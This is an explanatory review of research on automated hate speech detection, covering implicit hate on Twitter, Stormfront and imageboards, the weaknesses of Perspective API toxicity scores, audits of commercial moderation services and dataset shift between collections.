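ElSherief and colleagues started with the eight largest ideological clusters of American hate groups listed by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation. They collected everything that the three most-followed accounts in each cluster posted from 2015 to 2017, about 4.7 million tweets, and kept those containing at least one of the 25 words most typical of each ideology.

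They then filtered out open abuse by deleting every tweet that HateSonar, an older classifier trained on tweets, labelled offensive, and every remaining tweet that contained a term from HateBase or a list of swear words. A term list like the one Israeli and Tsur used would therefore match almost no tweets in this corpus. The filter also removed many of the tweets that would have been easiest for HateSonar and Perspective to classify, so the test is harder for them than a random sample of the same accounts' tweets would be.

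Three crowd workers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. This yielded 4,909 implicitly hateful tweets, 933 explicitly hateful ones and 13,291 that were neither. When crowd workers tried to sort tweets into the six forms, they agreed less than 30% of the time, so three trained research assistants took over. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 at the start and 0.55 halfway through.

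Inferiority, irony and threats were still rare, so ElSherief and colleagues added more posts of these kinds, taking some from 364,300 unlabelled tweets using a BERT classifier and others from two other datasets, including the Gab Hate Corpus. The finished corpus holds 22,584 posts, nearly all from Twitter.

The detectors had to separate implicit hate from harmless posts. The SVMs and BERT models were trained on 60% of the corpus, while HateSonar and Perspective were not trained on it.

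| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateSonar | 39.9 | 48.6 | 43.8 | 54.6 |
| Perspective | 50.1 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 63.7 |
| SVM, pretrained word vectors | 56.5 | 65.3 | 60.6 | 69.0 |
| SVM, TF-IDF word weights | 59.5 | 68.8 | 63.9 | 71.6 |
| SVM, word counts | 61.4 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 72.7 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 78.3 |
| BERT, extra training examples | 67.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 77.5 |

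Each row's precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about 36% of the test posts were hateful. A program that flagged every post would have an F1 of about 53, and one that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of about 64%. Perspective was hardly better than these baselines, with an F1 of 55.2 and an accuracy of 63.7%. It flagged 61% of the hateful posts but also about 35% of the harmless ones. HateSonar did worse, flagging 49% of the hateful posts and 42% of the harmless ones.

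The SVMs did much better than Perspective. They had learned which ordinary words tend to accompany hate in these accounts' tweets. Hateful posts are about certain subjects and use the words associated with them, even when none of those words is hateful. The SVM with word counts found slightly more of the hateful posts than plain BERT (68% against 66%), but it wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless posts, compared with BERT's 15%. BERT's better use of context therefore mainly reduced false positives among posts that mentioned the same subjects.

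ElSherief and colleagues made extra training examples by translating tweets into Russian and back. With these, BERT found more of the hateful tweets but also raised more false alarms. Adding information about the people and groups in each tweet from the public knowledge bases Wikidata and ConceptNet did not improve the results further.

The best BERT model missed 36% of the incitement, 30% of the white grievance and 23% of the stereotypes, but only 12% of the inferiority posts, 9% of the irony and 6% of the threats. The low rate for irony doesn't show that irony is easy to detect, because the three forms with the fewest misses are the ones ElSherief and colleagues had enlarged with posts chosen by a classifier, which they acknowledge may be easier than others. Many of these added posts must have been in the test, because implicit hate made up 36% of the test but only 27% of the tweets the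 crowd had labeled as implicit hate or harmless.

They also read 100 of the hateful posts that this model missed and sorted them by difficulty, sometimes giving a post more than one label:

| What made the post difficult | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| The way it presents a group or person, as in the headline about the convictions | 25% |
| An implied link between statements, as in "I like him and he's white" | 19% |
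| Colloquial or idiomatic phrasing | 17% |
| Irony | 15% |
| Codes such as the echo | 15% |
| Assumptions about society, such as that people who depend on others are inferior | 11% |
| Metaphor | 7% |

Only about one in seven misses involved a code. If the same holds elsewhere, a detector taught every code in use would still miss most of the implicit hate it misses now. As with van Aken and colleagues' figures for rare words, there is no matching count for the hateful posts the model caught.

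The model too readily flagged non-hateful posts containing words such as "Jew" and "Black", because these words were so common in the hateful posts. It also tended to classify any discussion of diversity as white grievance.

Most of the harmless posts came from the same hate groups' accounts as the hateful ones, and nearly all came from one mainstream platform. Perspective therefore failed here even though the platform did not change. This is good evidence that indirect language causes it to fail, but it does not show how much of the hate on Gab or 4chan is indirect.

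### Implicit hate on 4chan, 8chan and Stormfront

In a hand count from April 2019, two coders sorted 5,981 comments, about 2,000 from each of three boards: 4chan's /pol/, the board of the same name on 8chan (a similar but more extreme imageboard), and r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump community that Reddit later banned. They counted insults and threats as explicit hate. Implicit hate covered negative stereotypes, disinformation and conspiracy theories about a group, glorification of the writer's own group, and support for ideologies such as Nazism. A comment could be both, and the last two rows of the table follow from this overlap.

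| | r/The_Donald | 4chan /pol/ | 8chan /pol/ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hate speech | 13.8% | 24.0% | 34.4% |
| Explicit | 5.0% | 16.5% | 19.7% |
| Implicit | 10.4% | 12.4% | 23.8% |
| Implicit only | 8.8% | 7.5% | 14.7% |
| Implicit only, as a share of the hateful comments | 64% | 31% | 43% |

Across the three boards, 43% of the hateful comments expressed hate only implicitly, so a detector that caught every insult and threat would still have missed them. The share was highest on r/The_Donald, a board on mainstream Reddit, and lowest on 4chan's /pol/, where people insult one another freely. A detector that failed only on implicit hate would therefore miss a larger share of the hate on r/The_Donald than on /pol/. Implicit hate is common on fringe platforms but not unique to them.

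The coders interpreted "implicit" broadly, however. About a quarter of the hateful comments supported Nazism or white supremacy, and most readers would not call praise of Hitler subtle. The coders also counted attacks on political opponents, as the students who labelled Parler posts seem to have done. The coders looked only at text, although much imageboard content is pictures.

Stormfront users are polite, but they write about race constantly. *Very Fine People*, a study by Hemphill and Hosterman for ADL, compared about 275,000 Stormfront posts and 756,000 tweets from "alt-right" accounts with 510,000 comments from Reddit's most popular communities. Swearing was common on Reddit but rare on Stormfront, where users also seldom wrote slurs. "White" or "whites" appeared in 19% of Stormfront posts, and "Jews" in about one post in 20, compared with one in 10,000 on Reddit. Stormfront users preferred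 plural nouns such as "Blacks" where Reddit users wrote "Black people", and they attached "white" to words that usually stand alone, as in "white genocide".

Detectors could use these writing habits, but common ways of preparing text remove some of them. Many programs reduce each word to its root before counting, which turns "Blacks" into "Black" and erases the distinction. Hemphill and Hosterman argue that general toxicity detectors such as Perspective flag too much profanity and overlook polite white supremacist posts.

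ElSherief and colleagues compared earlier datasets and found swear words in about 70% of the hateful tweets in HateSonar's training data, which had been collected by searching for HateBase terms. Swear words appeared in 28% of the hateful posts in a random sample from Gab and in only 8% of the hateful sentences from Stormfront. A classifier trained on those tweets would learn that hate usually comes with swearing, which is seldom true on Stormfront.

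Hemphill and Hosterman also trained a classifier that weighs single words and pairs of words, and it told Stormfront posts from Reddit comments with 91% accuracy. "Anti-white" was the strongest sign of Stormfront. That accuracy is weaker evidence of hate speech detection than it seems, because Reddit users talk far more about games, and a program that counts words can separate almost any two forums with different subjects. Most individual Stormfront posts may not even be hateful, since only 11% of the Stormfront sentences in deHateBERT's training data were.

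Hemphill and Hosterman found the same habits among the Twitter accounts as on Stormfront, and concluded that white supremacists do not adapt their language to a general audience. Mulhall reported the opposite about Patriotic Alternative. Both findings may be right, since Hemphill and Hosterman did not follow the same people across the two sites and could study only the tweets that Twitter had left up.

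### Fine-tuned models and large language models since 2021

Fine-tuned models have become somewhat better at detecting implicit hate. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, trained several models on the *Latent Hatred* tweets. NV-Embed, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns text into a list of numbers for a classifier, had the best F1 for hateful tweets. It scored 74.0, with 69% precision and 80% recall, compared with 70.4 for the best BERT model of 2021. The real improvement is probably larger than four points, because only 29% of the tweets in the newer test were hateful, which makes a high F1 harder to reach.

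Cheremetiev and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over to other collections by training a small classifier on NV-Embed's numbers from one dataset and running it on another. Trained on *Latent Hatred*, the classifier had a macro-averaged F1 of 79.8 there and 72.7 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of offensive and harmless posts from sites including Reddit and Twitter. Trained on the Social Bias posts, it scored 85.6 there and 63.6 on *Latent Hatred*. Training on implicit hate seems to transfer to other kinds of offensive post better than the reverse.

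Large language models without special training have done no better. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tweets directly. Its F1 for the hateful class was 65, the same as for a small classifier they had trained on the tweets. The trained classifier reached 69 when it received each tweet with a paragraph of background written by Gemini.

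The background sometimes introduced errors. One tweet warned that becoming a "groyper", a follower of an American far-right movement, ruins lives. The classifier correctly passed the tweet without the background, but flagged it when also given Gemini's explanation of what groypers believe. Overall, the background caused 187 new false alarms and 158 new misses, but it corrected more errors than it caused.

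Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, report similar figures for GPT-4, which classified 64.5% of their *Latent Hatred* sample correctly, against 75.4% of the Social Bias posts. They built a system that sorts posts by the kind of help needed to interpret them. It sends posts with a plain surface meaning to a small BERT model, looks up the allusions in others, and has a language model infer the missing context of the rest. This raised accuracy on *Latent Hatred* to 69.6%. The system was least accurate (63.7%) on the posts it had sorted as plain, which suggests that some of them weren't. Using a language model for those as well raised the figure to 71.0% but took far longer.

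GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old models by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may well do better.

The lowest recent scores need more caution. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and five other models. Before augmentation, all six models had macro-averaged F1 scores below 50 on *Latent Hatred*, which Nge and colleagues call the Hate Corpus, but between 84 and 91 on Qian and colleagues' Gab and Reddit posts. Nge and colleagues attribute the gap to implicit hate. But they count 34,183 tweets in *Latent Hatred*, which has 22,584, and two of their models had AUCs of 0.31 and 0.40. In a two-way test, AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Models that do worse than guessing after training suggest a fault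 in the data or labels, so the gap is probably exaggerated.

Many researchers have not thoroughly tested their detectors on implicit hate. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies published from 2017 to 2025. More than half used transformers or large language models, but only 17 (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate. A high score in one of the other 39 may be weak evidence of how well a detector handles posts without hateful words.

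### Disputes over the label

Some of a detector's apparent errors on implicit hate may be disagreements over the label. Cheremetiev and colleagues found a tweet that sarcastically presented diversity as "brainwashing" white people into accepting their destruction. Their model confidently classified it as hateful, and many readers would agree, but the tweet's official label is "not hate". Brook and Markov's examples include "Fight me, communists", which *Latent Hatred* labels as hate although communists are a political group.

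Annotators of other datasets have had the same trouble. In *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, about 16% of the implicitly hateful tweets needed more than a simple majority vote to label, compared with 6% of the explicit ones. Annotators disagreed most often about tweets that relied on a cultural or historical reference.

Annotators' disagreements are not all due to carelessness. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports that labels vary with who the annotator is and whom the post attacks. Transgender women, for instance, were more sensitive than others to hatred of gay, lesbian and bisexual people. A majority vote therefore depends partly on who the annotators are.

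Classifiers score much lower on posts whose labels are disputed. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators labeled posts as hateful, offensive or normal. A BERT model correctly classified roughly 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of those on which they disagreed. Training it on the distribution of votes instead of the majority label left the gap just as wide. Some of the gap must come from difficulty, since posts that divide people are often hard to interpret, but the comparison cannot separate difficulty from differences of opinion.

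In *Latent Hatred*, all three crowd workers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets. Trained assistants then reviewed the 4,909 tweets that the crowd had labeled implicitly hateful and rejected 756, about 15%. A detector that always agreed with the assistants would therefore have a recall of only 85% against the crowd's labels. The best BERT model of 2021 had a recall of 73%, so disagreement over labels could explain at most about half of its misses.

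Disputed labels explain much less of Perspective's failure. The SVMs had the same disputed labels and still did far better, though part of their advantage may have come from learning the annotators' habits along with the signs of hate. Scoring every detector separately on the tweets that all three workers labelled alike would be a fairer test, because disagreement over labels could not explain a failure there.

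## Toxicity scores used to measure hate speech

Perspective probably struggles with implicit hate because Jigsaw built it to predict toxicity, which is not the same as hate speech. Disputed labels explain little of the problem. Researchers have nevertheless used its scores to measure hate on Gab, Telegram and 4chan, and to compare such sites with Twitter. Posts can contain profanity without hate, or express hate politely, so ranking platforms by toxicity may partly rank them by how much their users swear.

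### What a toxicity score estimates

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Users can also request separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat, sexually explicit language and identity attack, which is the closest of these to hate speech.

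Jigsaw's definition of toxicity makes sense given the project's origin. Rieder and Skop (2021) recount in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that the project grew out of a meeting with women whom the Gamergate campaign had harassed online, and that Jigsaw's staff concluded that abuse does harm by silencing people. The definition suits a newspaper's comment section but suits Stormfront badly, because regulars there won't leave when somebody politely describes Jews as a problem.

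To train the main model, Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and other sources on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. The score predicts what share of readers will object to a comment, not how severe it is, so a swear word that everybody recognises can score higher than a threat that half the readers miss. The score also depends on who rates the comments. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan toxic.

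*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API and identifies further problems with it. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions to crowd workers required only one of the two. Because the model receives only the text of a comment, a reply gets the same score regardless of what it is replying to.

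Jigsaw also normalised the scores on a set of comments in which half were toxic, whereas on most sites far fewer are. Suppose that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in the balanced set are toxic. A score of 0.7 is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds that a comment with this score is toxic are:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12

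A comment with the same score has about an 11% probability of being toxic on a site with few toxic comments, and a 50% probability on a site where 30% of comments are toxic. The calculation assumes that toxic comments are similar on both sites, which is optimistic. Researchers generally count a post as toxic if it scores above a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7, and the same cut-off produces a much larger proportion of false alarms on a site with few toxic comments than on /pol/.

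### Two posts in the wrong order

Suppose ten people rate two posts. The first is "Well, shit. The fucking boiler has died again." The second is "I wish Muslims well, but they are by nature less honest than other people." Seven call the first toxic because of the swearing. Only four call the second toxic, because its tone is calm and almost kind.

| | Boiler post | Post about Muslims |
|---|---|---|
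| Raters who call it toxic | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Raters who call it an identity attack | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Hate speech | No | Yes |

A model that predicted these raters perfectly would give the posts toxicity scores of 0.7 and 0.4, so a cut-off of 0.5 would flag only the post about the boiler. Both scores are correct estimates of toxicity, but they rank the posts in the wrong order for hate speech. Changing the cut-off cannot fix this, because any value low enough to flag the second post also flags the first. The identity attack scores, 0 and 0.8, would rank the posts correctly. This fits Mihaljević and Steffen's result on German posts, where identity attack scores caught far more antisemitism than toxicity scores did.

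The identity attack score has its own weakness, since a model can learn to react to the mere name of a group. Jigsaw's own slides show that a naively trained model gave a toxicity score of 0.82 to a sentence announcing that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw's developers added Wikipedia articles containing the names of minorities to the training data as examples of non-toxic text to reduce such errors. This was reasonable, but it may also have taught the model that calm prose about a minority is harmless, and many Stormfront users write about minorities in calm prose.

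These errors can make the less hateful of two sites look more toxic. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 posts on a gaming forum contain harmless swearing and 10 express hate politely, while on a white supremacist forum 20 contain harmless swearing and 200 express hate politely. A detector that flags 70% of the swearing and 25% of the polite hate would flag about 143 posts per 1,000 on the gaming forum and 64 on the white supremacist forum. The gaming forum would look more than twice as toxic, though it has a twentieth as many hateful posts. These numbers are exaggerated, but Hemphill and Hosterman found that people swear much less on Stormfront than on Reddit.

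Researchers have often assumed that toxicity and hate speech go together. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which uses Perspective to check whether language models have produced hate speech, states the assumption "that hate speech should receive a high toxicity score". In their review, Hartmann and colleagues found that some papers use identity attack as a stand-in for hate speech and acknowledge the difference. Others use the toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that it measures something different. The difference can be large. On tweets by members of Congress, no cut-off gave Perspective an F1 above 0.33 against human judgements of incivility.

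### QAnon posts on Twitter, Parler and Gab

*Comparing the Language of QAnon-related content on Parler, Gab, and Twitter* (Šipka, Hannák and Urman, 2021) gives the clearest example of the two measures disagreeing about alternative platforms. The researchers collected posts with the hashtag #QAnon, which refers to a conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump fights a secret ring of child abusers, from 7 December 2020 to 10 January 2021. After removing non-English posts, they had 12,325 tweets, 78,892 Parler posts and 6,708 Gab posts. They counted the posts containing a HateBase term and compared the sites' Perspective scores.

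| | Twitter | Parler | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a hate term | 2.8% | 2.66% | 4.77% |
| Severe toxicity, hashtags included | Similar to Gab | Highest | Similar to Twitter |
| Severe toxicity, hashtags removed | Above Parler | Lowest until 6 January | Above Parler |
| Identity attack | Similar to Gab | Highest | Similar to Twitter |
| Insult | Above Gab | Above Gab | Lowest |
| Average hashtags per post | 4.6 | 39.3 | 26.3 |
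| Average length in characters | 155 | 562 | 513 |

Gab had by far the largest share of posts with hate terms, but its Perspective scores were similar to Twitter's, and slightly lower for insults. Parler scored worst, mainly because its users filled posts with "hashtag walls", Šipka and colleagues' term for long blocks of tags that often had nothing to do with the post. Three quarters of the Parler posts contained more hashtags than other words. When Šipka and colleagues removed the tags, Parler's average severe toxicity fell below that of both other sites, except for a sharp rise after the Capitol riot.

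Part of the disagreement probably comes from whom people were insulting. The discussion on Twitter was largely critical of QAnon, and a tweet that calls its believers idiots is an insult but not hate speech. Tweets that mentioned Trump had an average insult score of 0.50, against 0.44 for those that mentioned Joe Biden. Perspective may have measured insults quite well.

The hate terms are only a rough guide too. Šipka and colleagues did not have people label the posts, so they could not check either measure against human judgement. They deleted a HateBase word such as "apple" or "snowflake" only if every use of it in their posts was harmless, so they kept words that were usually but not always harmless. The Gab posts came from 501 users, so a few prolific users could have raised the figure. Twitter had been removing QAnon material since July 2020, and the remaining tweets were probably milder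 than the deleted ones.

Still, earlier counts put the sites in the same order. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (Zannettou, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2018) found a HateBase term in 12% of posts on /pol/, about twice the rate on Gab, which had about twice the rate on Twitter. These counts covered all subjects, so the gap between Gab and Twitter is not limited to discussion of QAnon. However, neither slur lists nor toxicity scores can show which site has more implicit hate.

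Perspective may also have ignored the ends of many posts. It accepts texts of up to 20 kilobytes, but Talas and Hutchings, in *Hacker's Paradise*, found that it scores only the first 501 characters. They discovered the limit while testing Perspective on song lyrics from a cybercrime forum, and they point out that anyone can hide abuse by putting 501 harmless characters before it. Jigsaw's published documentation omits the limit. Tweets could have at most 280 characters, so in Šipka and colleagues' comparison the limit could affect only Parler and Gab, where the average post, including hashtags, was longer than 501 characters on both platforms. Talas and Hutchings reported the limit in 2023, so it is uncertain whether it already applied when Šipka and colleagues scored the posts.

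### Other platforms and other languages

Several other studies of fringe sites rely on the same scores. One from 2018 found that 90% of Gab posts scored below 0.7 for toxicity, but many polite or coded hateful posts would also score below 0.7. A study of QAnon communities found that the posts of "Q", the anonymous source of the theory, were less toxic than those of his followers on 4chan and Voat, a defunct imitation of Reddit. That may be true, but Q wrote cryptic hints, which score low whatever they imply.

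Language can distort such comparisons too. Hoseini and colleagues found that German and Portuguese Telegram messages about QAnon from 2019 to 2021 were more toxic than English ones. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on the German result. Machine-translating German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines into English lowered their median Perspective score from 0.132 to 0.012. Scores for Italian tweets hardly changed after translation, so translation alone does not explain the drop. On average, a moderator using Perspective would remove four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Just ten exact values also made up more than a tenth of the German scores, which suggests a fault in the model.

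The same fault might partly explain another result. Rye and colleagues used Perspective to score comments on Dissenter, Gab's tool for commenting on any web page, and found that comments on deutschland.de were the second most toxic of any site. This ranking is doubtful if many of those comments were in German, though the fault would not have affected comments in English.

Perspective can detect abusive language in general almost as well as a specialised classifier. Nogara and colleagues cite a test on German Telegram messages in which Perspective had an F1 of 53.50% and a classifier built for the purpose had 54.75%. Neither performed well.

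### A measure that changes without notice

Nogara and colleagues ran their tests in 2022 and 2023. Jigsaw did not always announce when it retrained the model, so nobody can tell whether the German fault was already present when others scored earlier messages. The model's design also changed. The early production models represented each word by a list of numbers, whereas *A New Generation of Perspective API* describes a single multilingual model that reads text without a fixed vocabulary.

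Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much Perspective scores had changed over time. They took RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web with Perspective scores from 2020 or earlier, and rescored it in February 2023. The number of openings scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. They also rescored the output of 37 language models in a public benchmark that was only about six months old. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, with a lower rank meaning more toxic.

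Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain its model, since slurs and coded terms change. But comparing the 2018 figure for Gab with a new score for another site would probably make the other site look less toxic than it was. Šipka and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring all three platforms in one study.

### An audit of five commercial services

Other companies' services might do better at finding hate speech if Perspective's only problem were its definition of toxicity. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested this by sending more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. The table gives error rates on two of the study's four datasets. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences about minorities, most of them without slurs. Civil Comments consists of comments from news sites that Jigsaw had people label for toxicity.

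| | ToxiGen: hateful sentences missed | ToxiGen: harmless ones flagged | Civil Comments: toxic comments missed | Civil Comments: harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google's text moderation | 35.5% | 39.1% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 5.6% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.9% | 3.3% |

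Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen but only a fifth of the toxic comments in Civil Comments, where the labels matched its purpose. The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a misprint, because half of the sentences were hateful and its accuracy of 70.3% would require it to miss about 54% of them. In that case, Amazon missed the fewest after Google's service, which caught more only because it flagged much of the text, hateful or not.

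Many of Perspective's misses on ToxiGen come from the cut-off. Its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one, but most hateful sentences still fell below the cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch more of them, and on ToxiGen it would seem to flag few harmless sentences because those sentences are mild. HateXplain, which contains real posts from Twitter and Gab, better represents an alternative platform. On HateXplain, Perspective's AUC was only 0.70 and it already flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts, so a lower cut-off would flag even more.

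All five services relied heavily on group names. When Hartmann and colleagues replaced a word for a majority group with "gay" and changed nothing else, the hate score rose by 0.24 on average. Datasets may be the cause. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing a neutral word for a minority were labelled as hate. Zannettou and colleagues read random samples of 100 posts containing such words on fringe sites and found much lower rates. Among posts with the word "jew", 42% were hateful on both /pol/ and Gab. Among posts with "black", 43% were hateful on /pol/ and 28% on Gab. A detector that flagged every post containing "black" would therefore be wrong more often than right on both sites.

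Some of the errors may be mistakes in the labels. The auditors read a sample of each service's errors. Among the sampled sentences that were labeled hateful but that Perspective missed, they judged 11% not to be hateful and were unsure about another 12%.

### Academic datasets that disagree

Replacing Perspective with a model trained on "hate speech" data still leaves it unclear what the model measures, because datasets with similar names count different things. In *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) examined 63 datasets covering subjects from hate speech to bullying and profanity, and noted that three of them dominate the field. In *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, Yuan and Rizoiu (2022) trained one model on several datasets at once. To test it on a dataset it had not seen, they sorted the labels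 of all nine datasets in their study into harmful and harmless. The table shows five of the nine.

| Dataset | What counts as harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (Twitter) | Hate and offensive language | 83% |
| Qian and colleagues (Gab) | Hate | 42% |
| HatEval (Twitter) | Hate against immigrants or women | 42% |
| Waseem (Twitter) | Racism and sexism | 32% |
| Stormfront | Hate, judged on a single sentence | 10% |

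The boiler post could well count as harmful under the Davidson labels because it swears, but it would count as harmless in the other four datasets. The post about Muslims would count as hate in most of these datasets but not in HatEval, because it mentions neither immigrants nor women. The share of harmful posts in the Davidson tweets, which also trained HateSonar, is twice that in Qian and colleagues' Gab posts. This doesn't show that Twitter is more hateful than Gab, because the two datasets were collected and labeled differently.

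Models that Yuan and Rizoiu trained on one dataset generally did badly on another, even when both came from Twitter. Pairs of datasets from the same research team were often an exception. Qian and colleagues' Gab and Reddit datasets, for example, cover different platforms but share a definition of hate speech and a collection method. This suggests that a shared definition can matter more than a shared platform, though the keywords used to find the posts may matter just as much.

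### The end of the service

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. It says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate service of this kind has fallen.

From January, nobody will be able to repeat a study that used the scores. Until then, a reader who suspects that the 501-character limit distorted Šipka and colleagues' comparison, or that the German fault distorted Hoseini's, can still score old posts with the current model, but not with the 2021 model. Researchers who kept their results are in a better position. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used Perspective despite listing its weakness on implicit toxicity, describes storing every raw response.

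Hartmann and colleagues' review comes with an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive contains only identifiers and scores, so users have to obtain the texts from each dataset separately. Anyone developing a new detector can compare it with Perspective on those texts, but will not be able to score a new site, or new posts from Gab, on the same scale. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, will remain available to anyone who downloads it. However, its developers trained it on comments from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it has the same definition of toxicity as Perspective and the same poor fit to hate speech.

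## How much of the failure comes from the platform

A detector that does badly on Gab or Parler would probably also do badly on a new collection of tweets. Detectors trained on one Twitter collection and tested on another often lost more performance than detectors moved from Twitter to Telegram, or from Reddit to its imitator Voat. Most of these tests cannot isolate the effect of the platform, because the topics, labels and share of hateful posts changed at the same time.

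### Dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between a detector's training data and the data it meets in use. The difference can be in the words people use, the share of posts that are hateful, or the meaning of the labels. A formula shows where each of these matters:

odds that a post is hateful = (frequency of such posts among hateful posts / frequency among harmless posts) × (number of hateful posts / number of harmless posts)

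Suppose a word is 20 times as common in hateful posts as in harmless ones. The odds that a post containing it is hateful are 20 × 10/90 ≈ 2.2 on a site where 10% of posts are hateful, but 20 × 1/99 ≈ 0.2 on a site where 1% are. As with Perspective's scores, a detector trained on the first site would greatly overestimate how likely such posts are to be hateful on the second.

A change in vocabulary alters the 20, which reflects how strongly a word indicates hate. When Twitter users began to write "skypes" for Jews, a word that had been useless to a detector became strong evidence. Every number in the formula changes if the labels change meaning. If one team of annotators counts "Close the border. We have enough criminals already" as hateful and another doesn't, the same post ends up in different groups.

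A single score on a new dataset mixes the effects of the platform, the labels and the prevalence of hate speech. Researchers can remove most of the effect of prevalence by comparing recall and the share of harmless posts flagged, since neither depends directly on how many posts are hateful. They also need the same people to label both datasets by the same rules to remove the effect of the labels. Few researchers have done either. Shahi and Majchrzak note that many researchers train a detector on a single platform, with no guarantee that it will work on another.

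### Moving detectors between collections

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained the same simple classifier on each of six collections of posts and tested it on the other five. They merged every kind of abuse into one label, which reduced but did not remove the differences in how the collections define abuse. Three of the collections can be used to compare the effect of changing platforms with the effect of changing collections within one platform. One comes from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the other two, named after their lead compilers, Founta and Waseem, come from Twitter. The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores.

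| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia comments | Tested on Founta tweets | Tested on Waseem tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 |
| Founta tweets | 84.7 | 87.3 | 64.8 |
| Waseem tweets | 61.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 |

Moving a classifier between Wikipedia and the Founta tweets lowered its score by less than four points. Moving one between the two Twitter collections lowered its score by about 16 points in one direction and 26 in the other.

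Wiegand and colleagues blame how the posts were chosen. The Wikipedia and Founta collections are close to random samples, topped up with posts likely to be abusive. Waseem and a colleague instead searched for words likely to accompany abuse, and many of the sexist tweets they found were about women commentating on football. Over 70% of the sexist tweets came from two accounts, and 99% of the racist ones came from a single account. A classifier could therefore do well on this collection by recognising mentions of football or the writing style of one account.

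Wiegand and colleagues ran a classifier trained on the Waseem tweets on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labeled 70% of them abusive, though at most 5% were. When they removed 25 words with no real connection to abuse, such as "announcer", from the Waseem tweets and retrained the classifier, its F1 score on that collection fell from 80.5 to 74.7. In another collection, gathered by topic from Yahoo and other sources, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, so a detector trained on it would have trouble with ordinary discussions of Judaism.

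The way posts were selected is only part of the explanation. The Wikipedia and Founta collections also have the most openly worded abuse, with a listed abusive word in about 76% of the abusive posts, against 44% in the Waseem tweets. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, pointed out that the six collections differ in source as well as selection, and compared random samples with samples chosen by topic within one source at a time. On Wikipedia comments, an SVM had an F1 for abusive posts of 65.6 on the random samples and 52.0 on the samples chosen by topic. On news site comments, the figures were 33.7 and 28.9.

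The source therefore mattered more than the selection. But Razo and Kübler trained and tested within each source, so they measured how hard abuse is to detect there, not how much performance a detector loses when it is applied to another source. Their two sources also used different rating scales.

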